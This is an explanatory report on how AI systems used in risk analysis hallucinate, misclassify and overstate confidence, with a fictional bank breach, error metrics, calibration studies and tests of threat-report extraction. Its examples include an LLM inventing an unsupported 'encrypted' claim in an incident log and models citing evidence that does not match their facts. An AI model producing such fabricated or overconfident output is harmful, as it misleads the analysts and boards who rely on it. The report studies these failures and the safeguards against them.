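# Hallucination, misclassification and overconfidence in AI systems used for risk analysis, and the safeguards that address them

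## How AI is used in risk analysis and the errors it makes

Risk analysis means estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, to inform a decision. Banks do it before they lend, insurers before they set a premium, and security teams when an alarm goes off. Many of them now use artificial intelligence for part of the work. The AI can invent content, put an event in the wrong category, describe a plausible future that no evidence supports, or present a precise figure calculated from incomplete data. Organisations guard against these errors mainly by having a person check the output and by recording where each claim came from.

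### What a risk analyst produces

The simplest product of risk analysis is the incident log, a dated list of past events. A risk register lists events that might happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out a model register in its guidance *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Each entry has a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact, a planned response with its cost, and a named owner.

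Each entry is based on a scenario, a description of a chain of events leading to a loss. For a cyber risk, the scenario might name the source of the threat, the event, the weakness, the assets affected and the resulting harm. In one example from Quinn and colleagues, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, the data centre loses its connection, and the finance systems become unavailable.

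Analysts need to estimate a scenario's likelihood and consequences before anyone can act on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and with what consequences. Analysts may express likelihood and consequences in words such as "high", as scores on a scale, or as real quantities. If they use real quantities, they can multiply the two to get an expected loss. For example, a 5% yearly chance of losing £2 million is an expected loss of £100,000 a year.

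Staff then pass the registers up the organisation, merging them, converting them to common terms and ranking the results, until the board sees a page or dashboard of headline risks. Quinn and colleagues recommend consistent categories because the merging depends on them. They also suggest recording the assumptions behind an entry in a separate "risk detail record", which keeps the register short but makes it easy to leave the assumptions out when the summary is passed up.

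### Where AI enters

Risk departments used predictive models long before chatbots. These models learn from past cases and return a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default, or a label from a fixed list. Their output can be badly wrong, but they do not generate text, so they cannot add false sentences to a report.

A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to continue text, can read, classify, estimate and write, so it can be used at every stage of risk analysis. Staff use LLMs to summarise threat reports, draft log entries, propose scenarios, suggest probabilities and write the commentary under charts. An agent is an LLM with access to tools and some freedom to choose its next step. This freedom matters in alert triage, the first decision on whether to close a security alert or pass it to an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai,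 Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier automation followed a fixed procedure. An agent instead decides which further evidence to fetch.

Financial firms use all of these systems side by side. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including regulators and AI vendors. Among the financial firms, 75% had adopted classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents, though more than half of the agent users were still running pilots. Three quarters were at least piloting AI for data visualisation, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, collected self-reported answers from about 100 firms. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*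 (2026), a Chinese news report, 80% of the responding firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

Security teams have made the most progress using AI for writing tasks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and collected 15 uses of LLMs. The interviewees rated summarising threat intelligence and drafting incident reports as useful and feasible. Most wanted help with triage but did not want to hand it over to an LLM.

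Banks' checks on their models date from the era of predictive models. US supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 required banks to validate quantitative models before using them for decisions. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that most banks skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants by classing them as productivity tools. Risk.net's *Risk Management* page reports that of 13 banks canvassed, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate LLMs as models by default.

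### One incident, from alert to board report

In a fictional example, an intruder steals the password to a bank's service account, a login used by software. At 2:14 on a Tuesday morning, the intruder uses the account to copy a large file of customer data to an outside address. A detection rule flags the transfer and adds an alert to the queue.

Misclassification means putting an event in the wrong category. For example, a triage agent searches for other activity by the same account, finds nothing, and wrongly labels the event a misconfigured backup. The search came back empty because nobody had connected the server's logs to the search tool. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, four of five LLM approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. LLMs can also mistake routine activity for an attack. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about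 an LLM that kept flagging scheduled nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble theft and the LLM had no information about the organisation's routine.

Next, an LLM drafts the entry for the incident log. The draft includes a false claim that the file was encrypted, which no log supports. This is a hallucination, meaning output presented as fact that neither the model's sources nor reality supports. The claim sounds plausible because incident reports often include such a sentence.

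At the end of the quarter, an analyst asks an LLM to turn the log into scenarios for the risk register. The model starts from a misconfigured backup and an encrypted file and describes a mild incident that takes some staff time, harms no customers, requires no notification and has a likely loss of £40,000. Each step follows from the one before, so the scenario is plausible, but it has no support because the model has cited no case and nobody has looked up what comparable leaks have cost.

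Finally, the board's dashboard reports that the bank contained 96.3% of its cyber incidents within a day. That is the correct percentage for 26 out of 27 incidents, but 4 of the bank's 16 business units had not yet sent in their data. If those units had nine incidents between them, the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 97%. That range excludes the theft, which is missing from the count because the bank filed it as an IT fault. Reporting 96.3% is false precision, which means giving a figure more exactly than the data allow.

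Each of these errors takes different work to expose. A log line somewhere in the bank contradicts the backup label, and inspecting the file would disprove the claim of encryption. The scenario is harder to refute because it concerns events that have not happened and might contain no false sentences. The dashboard is misleading because rows are missing from the spreadsheet, even though every number in it may be correct.

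An error at one step can also cause errors in later ones. The wrong category kept the theft out of the cyber figures, the invented encryption made the scenario's outcome mild, and the £40,000 will go into next year's total exposure. Qualifications tend to get dropped along the way. "Probably a backup" at triage becomes "a backup" in the log, and no board member can see that the search at 2:14 returned nothing. *AI Safety Under Uncertainty*, by Park, describes the same mechanism in chains of AI agents, where one hallucinated assumption about the state of a system can pass through later steps and into real operations. Park argues from cases and doesn't give a rate at which this happens. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies of general reasoning tasks in which an early error spread from agent to agent through their shared context.

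An error can just as well start late. A dashboard can mislead when every triage decision beneath it was sound.

### How to measure the errors

Suppose a triage system handles 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. It flags 30 for an analyst and closes the rest.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Closed | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

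The two attacks that the system closed are false negatives, real cases that it missed. The 22 harmless alerts that it flagged are false positives. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 8 out of 30, or 27%. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A system that flagged every alert would have 100% recall but 1% precision. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.40 here.

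Accuracy is a poor measure of a system when attacks are rare. The system above classifies 976 of every 1,000 alerts correctly, but a system that closed every alert would classify 990 correctly.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real (1% in the table). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would contain 10 attacks. If the same system still caught 80% of attacks and flagged 22 in every 990 harmless alerts, it would find 8 attacks and raise about 2,222 false alarms. The lower base rate alone would reduce its precision from 27% to 0.4%.

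Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a model gives a probability of 70% on 50 occasions, a well-calibrated model will be right on about 35 of them. Overconfidence is stated confidence that exceeds actual accuracy. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

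ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, can hide overconfidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the ECE is 20 percentage points. If it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the ECE falls to 10 points, although the first 100 answers are as overconfident as before. ECE also ignores the direction of the gap, so it cannot distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one.

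Good calibration lets a bank set a confidence level below which the system abstains, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Models often guess instead, which Park attributes to training that favours text that fits what came before over text that has been verified.

### The two safeguards

In human review, a person checks AI output before anyone uses it and can correct or reject it. Review should work best against the wrong category and the unsupported scenario, since catching either takes knowledge that may not be in the data. An analyst who knew the bank's backup schedule would have questioned the label at triage, and a lawyer would have asked about the customers. Some security teams apply a four-eyes rule, under which two people must approve a document before its release. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), which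 draws on interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations, reports that some of these organisations let staff use generative AI only if they have the expertise to challenge its output. The known weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that it might set in when a tool works well and people skip a review, then skip it again. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires experiments.

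Provenance is a record of where a claim or figure came from and how it was changed. It should help most with invented details and with figures that look more complete than they are. A writer who had to attach a log line to the sentence about encryption would have found none, and the 96.3% would have reached the board with the note "12 of 16 units reporting". For generative AI, van der Meulen and colleagues recommend logging staff prompts, the model's outputs and any changes people then made, wherever the model affects a decision. They also point out that a system that retrieves company documents for a model inherits any faults in those documents, so an accurate record can still lead to a bad source. The record itself may also be wrong. An analyst warned Thurner and colleagues that the source citations AI systems give are not always reliable.

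### Why the evidence can disagree

Three tests of alert triage, all from 2026, produced widely different results. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an LLM agent achieved perfect precision and recall on six synthetic alerts. The reported scores imply that four of these represented attacks. A system that missed 40% of attacks in the long run would still catch all four about one time in eight. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a larger trial, with one set of 100 alerts and another of 35. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and also did well on the real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The five standard approaches they tested missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks, while their own redesigned system missed 3.1%.

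These results are compatible. Tsegai and colleagues explain that the benchmark used in the GPT-5 trial supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, while in their test the system had to work out what to look for. Real alerts also made up half of the set of 100, compared with 18% for Tsegai and colleagues and about 0.01% in the operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite. A precision figure from any of these tests would therefore not apply to a working security centre.

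Other kinds of evidence also differ in what they can show. Theory can show that some error is unavoidable under stated assumptions, but not how large it is in a particular bank. Benchmarks with known answers give exact error rates for tasks that may be tidier than the job. Scenarios and loss estimates often have no known answer, so researchers compare AI with panels of experts, who may all be wrong. Data audits can find missing or faulty records, though they seldom show which decision went wrong as a result. Reported incidents are real, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. In surveys and interviews people describe their own conduct, and Thurner and colleagues caution that their interviewees may have overstated how carefully they check AI output. Experiments on safeguards can isolate the effect of a review step or a source record, usually with participants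 who know they are being studied. Official rules establish what an organisation must do, but they are not evidence that it works.

Field evidence is the scarcest kind. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening, and only a small number came from live operations. Most of the rest used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

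## Theory and measurements of overconfidence in AI models

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and answer well, and judge progress largely by test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if every document is correct, and that the usual tests then reward guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version with an added experiment appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

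### Why correct training data still lead to errors

The theory compares writing a valid text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Then build a test set, half of it drawn from the training documents and half picked at random from the errors. Any language model can sort this set, because it assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count as "valid", and the rest count as "errors". The share of the test set that ends up on the wrong side is the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

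error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training documents. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test set will produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

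The factor of two comes from the test set being half valid texts and half errors. The model generates each error misclassified as valid with a probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test set. Misclassified valid texts also lead to generated errors. When δ is zero, the model puts as much probability below the threshold as the training documents do. Valid texts there can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

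Pretraining tends to make the calibration gap δ small, since a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down. A pretrained model is calibrated in this limited sense but still hallucinates. Given an unknown person's birthday to complete, it might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Unless it declines to answer, it outputs one of them, and a reader who sees "born on 7 March" cannot tell that the model gave the other 364 dates the same probability.

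No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a model can learn the date only if it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts are missing from that data. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times.

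The approximation can be loose because the full bound subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops from 20% to roughly 8%, and with 100 million it is 18%. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and that there is only one way to state each fact. It gives reason to expect an LLM to be unreliable on facts such as the loss from a small breach that one local newspaper reported once, but it doesn't give an error rate for any product that a bank might buy.

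Some hallucinations have other causes. Models used to miscount the letters in a word because they process text in chunks rather than letters, and they can repeat mistakes from their training data. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet LLMs have often made up citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

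### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit at best for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

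The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this value is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

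For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

A risk team could use the same rule to choose a confidence threshold. If the team thinks that a false entry in the incident log does nine times as much harm as a correct entry does good, the model should write an entry only when its confidence is above 90%. This threshold is useful only if the model's confidence scores distinguish entries that are 90% likely to be correct from those that are 60% likely.

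Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by always answering "I don't know".

One simple safeguard is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. With no stated penalty for wrong answers, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would show this as a decline. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

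### Objections to the theory

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although results like these are commonly read that way. A system that answered questions only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, likewise points out that models can abstain. The theorem applies to models with a small δ, and post-training can make δ large. A model's stated confidence could still be calibrated when δ is large, because δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts. For example, the model could be right on 80% of the answers that it labels "80% sure".

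Web search reduces hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues accept, and others expect that combining it with better models will solve the problem. But search sometimes finds nothing, and right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess in those cases too. Some questions, OpenAI adds, have no available answer whatever the size of the model, and risk analysts ask many of them.

The definition of an error is also unclear. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the document distribution. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theory avoids this by assuming that every text is either valid or an error. That assumption works for facts such as birthdays, but it is less clear how to apply it to a scenario about next year's losses, which nobody can yet mark as right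 or wrong.

The argument about grading is plausible but has only been tested indirectly. The SimpleQA experiment shows which version of a model would score best under each scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinated less. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty might not do so otherwise. An organisation that builds its own tool can at least put the threshold in the standing instructions.

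### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

Results vary widely around the average. GPT-4o got 36% of a set of logic puzzles right with an average confidence of 86%. On reading comprehension, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident. In another set, the models rated how likely ready-made answers, presented as their own, were to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false, yet Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, which suggests that LLMs may be unreliable at checking their own drafts.

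These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might guess that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, with a 35% probability of being within five years.

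US life tables give the correct probability, which is the sum, over each age from 73 to 83, of the chance of surviving to that age times the chance of dying at it. The tables also give the best score any guess could achieve, which is a continuous measure of difficulty. This score averages 56.8% across all the questions.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The explanation is partly statistical, because confidence is a noisy signal that varies less than accuracy and is therefore too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

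Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their confidence was much more accurate on LifeEval, averaging 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An LLM judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained among the answers without such signs, but there were only 35 to 45 of these for each of those two models and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that reasoning helps, because it showed almost no sign of memorisation and its expected calibration error was only 4 percentage points.

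All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps will not apply to the models of late 2026. The researchers also excluded 54 answers with hedges such as "maybe", for which their plan had no scoring rule, and every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form. This cut the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

The hard-easy effect is a particular problem for risk analysis because its questions are often hard. Rare events and narrow estimates resemble the one-year margin more than the 20-year one. Suppose a bank accepts any LLM output with a stated confidence above 80%, whether it is a fact extracted from a report or a range for a loss. If the bank chose that threshold using easy cases, it will accept too many errors on hard ones. It will also send human reviewers easy cases that the model got right.

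Feedback on forecasts of rare events is also scarce. A weather forecaster can compare forecasts with the weather every day. But if a model gives a serious outage a 1% chance per year and the real chance is 3%, a bank learns very little from ten years without one. A ten-year period without an outage has a 90% chance at the model's rate and a 74% chance at the real rate. Pooling many scenarios helps if someone records both the forecasts and the outcomes.

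### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of how models respond to factual questions they can't answer correctly, provides figures for somewhat newer models. The website Live in the Future compared the results and listed "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Of the questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, it answered 86% wrongly instead of declining. This does not mean that 86% of all its answers were false, because the rate excludes the questions it got right.

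The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. On those figures, the model gave false answers to 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for every correct one. Live in the Future concluded that it gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one by dividing the 86% by the model's accuracy of 57%, as if both were shares of all questions.

A lower hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a reader will see fewer false answers, either. For example, model A might get 70 of 100 questions right, get 15 wrong and decline 15, while model B gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. A's hallucination rate is 50% and B's is 25%, but 18% of the answers A gives are false, compared with 27% of B's. A buyer therefore needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

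Effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before answering, also make the comparison harder. The website listed GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and Claude Opus 4.7 at "max". Each developer defines its own settings, so differences between them could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap between 86% and 36% is large, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains and configures a model. This fits the view that hallucination results partly from incentives.

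### Turning forecasts into words

Risk reports often use words like "very likely" instead of numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether LLMs choose such words well when another model has already made the forecast. They simulated forecasts with 100 probability distributions, combining ten levels of likelihood (from 5% to 95%) with ten levels of concentration (how tightly the forecast clusters around its most likely value). They drew 100 values from each distribution and put them in a prompt.

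Nine LLMs then chose one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The prompts covered six contexts: floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random an LLM's word choice is, giving each model 60,000 prompts in total.

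The consistency score measures how often a model chose the same term for the same input. Calibration here is a score from 0 to 1 for whether stronger terms went with higher numbers, reduced if the model left some of the seven terms unused. It does not measure how well confidence matches accuracy.

| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
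|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

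Most models were fairly consistent, though Olmo was not. Every model except the small DeepSeek one did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. On uncertainty, the models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the forecast. Context changed the results for most models without a clear pattern, and results were not systematically better or worse on high-stakes subjects. Higher temperatures made most models less consistent and slightly better calibrated, because the models used a wider range of words.

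Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble working out the likelihood and spread from 100 raw numbers by putting the most likely value and the concentration directly in the prompt. Calibration did not improve for any model, although it varied less between contexts. They conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic.

Six of the nine models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 is the only large commercial model. The general conclusion about LLMs is therefore based mainly on models that a bank would be unlikely to choose for this job. GPT-5.4's likelihood terms differed from the reference ranges experts use by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models. All nine tended to overstate likelihood.

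The low uncertainty scores also need careful interpretation. Under the scoring formula, a model that used only two of the seven terms, in perfect order, would score 0.36, about the same as GPT-5.4. The simulated forecasts were also all fairly precise. For a likelihood of 45%, the standard deviation ranged from about 7 percentage points to less than 2, so a sensible analyst might never have called one "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of each forecast instead of its concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still well below its 0.96 for likelihood, so the weakness seems real but smaller than the original score suggests.

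A bank that already has a probability doesn't need an LLM to choose the term for it. A fixed table that assigns "very likely" to a set range of probabilities always gives the same term for the same probability, and readers can look up what the term means.

### Whether miscalibration explains the other failures

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that many LLM failures are forms of miscalibration, and they distinguish four forms. First, a model may fail to produce outcomes at the requested frequencies. For example, GPT-4o picks 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Second, a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. Third, its answers may cover too little of the range of valid answers. Fourth, it may misjudge its own competence and so fail to use a tool or ask for help.

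All four have counterparts in risk analysis. An LLM that generates loss scenarios might repeat the typical ones and leave out unusual ones that are just as valid. If a bank estimated probabilities by counting these scenarios, it would be measuring how often the model generates each kind of loss rather than how likely that loss is. The triage agent that closed the alert after an empty search misjudged whether it had enough evidence to decide.

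This is a useful way to sort failures, and it suggests asking of any output what range of answers the model gave and what range it should have given. There is less support for the stronger idea that the failures share a root in the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. If they did, we would expect a model that does well on one form to do well on the others. But given the same forecasts, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect at describing likelihood and much weaker at describing uncertainty. And in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models produce errors because they match the probabilities in their training text, so calibration in one sense leads to hallucination.

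Hu and colleagues anticipate part of this. They call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal" and don't expect a single fix to address all four forms. But they argue that separate fixes only move the problem, since a filter that detects hallucinations must also be calibrated. They also doubt that better models will solve it, citing work by Cao and colleagues in which models of 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than much smaller ones. The results for reasoning models in LifeEval suggest otherwise, at least for stated confidence. Both findings could hold, because increasing a model's size is different from improving its reasoning.

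Some errors in risk analysis are unrelated to a model's confidence. The bank's incomplete dashboard would have been just as misleading if a person had made it.

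## Hallucination in tests on cyber threat reports

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model can answer from memory. In risk analysis, an LLM usually has a document to work from, which should make it less likely to invent facts. Threat reports are well suited to testing this because researchers can compare a model's output with both the report and an answer key.

Security companies publish threat reports about attacks they have investigated. Analysts turn each report into structured facts, mainly which group attacked, which vulnerability it exploited and which techniques it used. A bank can compare those facts with its own systems, decide what to patch first and estimate how likely a similar attack is. Analysts identify publicly known vulnerabilities by their CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers and techniques by their standard names in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as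 "Spearphishing Link".

### Early scores came from short texts

Several early papers reported that LLMs could extract such facts with a precision of 83% to 89%. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, pointed out that those tests used inputs of only 18 to 106 words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. Precision was 67% to 72% for vulnerabilities and 53% to 68% for attack techniques. For group names it was 87% to 89%, no lower than in the earlier papers.

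Length is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the audit did not isolate its effect, because the earlier papers also used different texts and scoring rules. Mezzi and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was the real difficulty. A full report often mentions other groups, or older attacks by the same group, and a model can mistake details about these for details of the attack in question.

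They also concluded that putting worked examples in the prompt did not significantly help, although in their own results the examples raised precision on vulnerabilities by six or seven percentage points for every model.

### What the errors consist of

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, used the same public collection to identify the errors. The collection covers 354 attack campaigns described in 315 reports. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, processed every report, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol served as a stronger control for the main measurements. Qian registered pass marks before the evaluation and promised to report any miss as a negative result.

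The models found 81% to 99% of the facts in the answer key. But only 3% to 34% of the facts they listed were in it. These are the results for the 93 reports in the test set:

| | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall | GLM precision | GLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 34% | 96% | 28% | 98% |
| Vulnerabilities | 6% | 86% | 7% | 88% |
| Techniques | 30% | 81% | 17% | 81% |

GLM listed an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, while the answer key had at most two. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 6% and a recall of 90%.

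The models' average stated confidence was mostly above 80%, far higher than their precision, so the expected calibration error ranged from 53 to 94 percentage points.

To find out where the wrong facts came from, Qian first searched for them in the reports. At least 99.7% of the wrong vulnerabilities appeared somewhere in the text. Qian then drew a sample of 360 extracted facts from the two low-cost models. Two other LLMs judged whether each fact appeared in the report, whether it belonged to the attack in question and whether the model had linked it correctly. Qian weighted the results to represent the full output:

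| Type of extracted fact | Share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% |
| Part of the attack, but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| In the answer key, but judged not to be part of the attack | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Unclear or wrongly linked | 0.6% |

Qian describes these percentages as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only with the facts that matched the key included. Excluding those matches, about 75% of the errors were background mentions, 23% were missing from the key and 1.4% had no support.

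A fictional report describes a group that broke into a shipping company in 2026 through a new flaw in its remote-access software. A paragraph on the group's history mentions that it exploited a mail-server flaw in 2019. The model lists both flaws as exploited in the 2026 attack. The older CVE number is real and appears in the report, but the fact is misplaced because the attackers did not use that flaw in 2026. An invented fact would be a CVE number that appears nowhere in the report. If the attackers also used a minor third flaw that the answer key omits, the model would lose marks for correctly listing it.

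Misplaced facts could bias a risk estimate. If a bank had an LLM process 300 reports and then counted how often attackers exploited each flaw, the counts for famous old flaws would be too high, because many reports mention them as background. The bank might then overestimate the risk from flaws that attackers have largely stopped using.

Qian counts only invented facts as hallucinations, which is partly why the figure is so low. But the full claim that the group exploited the 2019 flaw in the 2026 attack is false and has no support in the report, so it is also a hallucination by the usual definition. Searching the report for the CVE number would expose an invented CVE but would miss this error, because the number does appear in the report.

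### Whether the facts match the cited evidence

The models also had to cite evidence for each fact. Qian found that the fact and the evidence matched between 19% and 51% of the time, depending on the model and how close the match had to be. Under the strictest rule, the rate was 24% for GLM, 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

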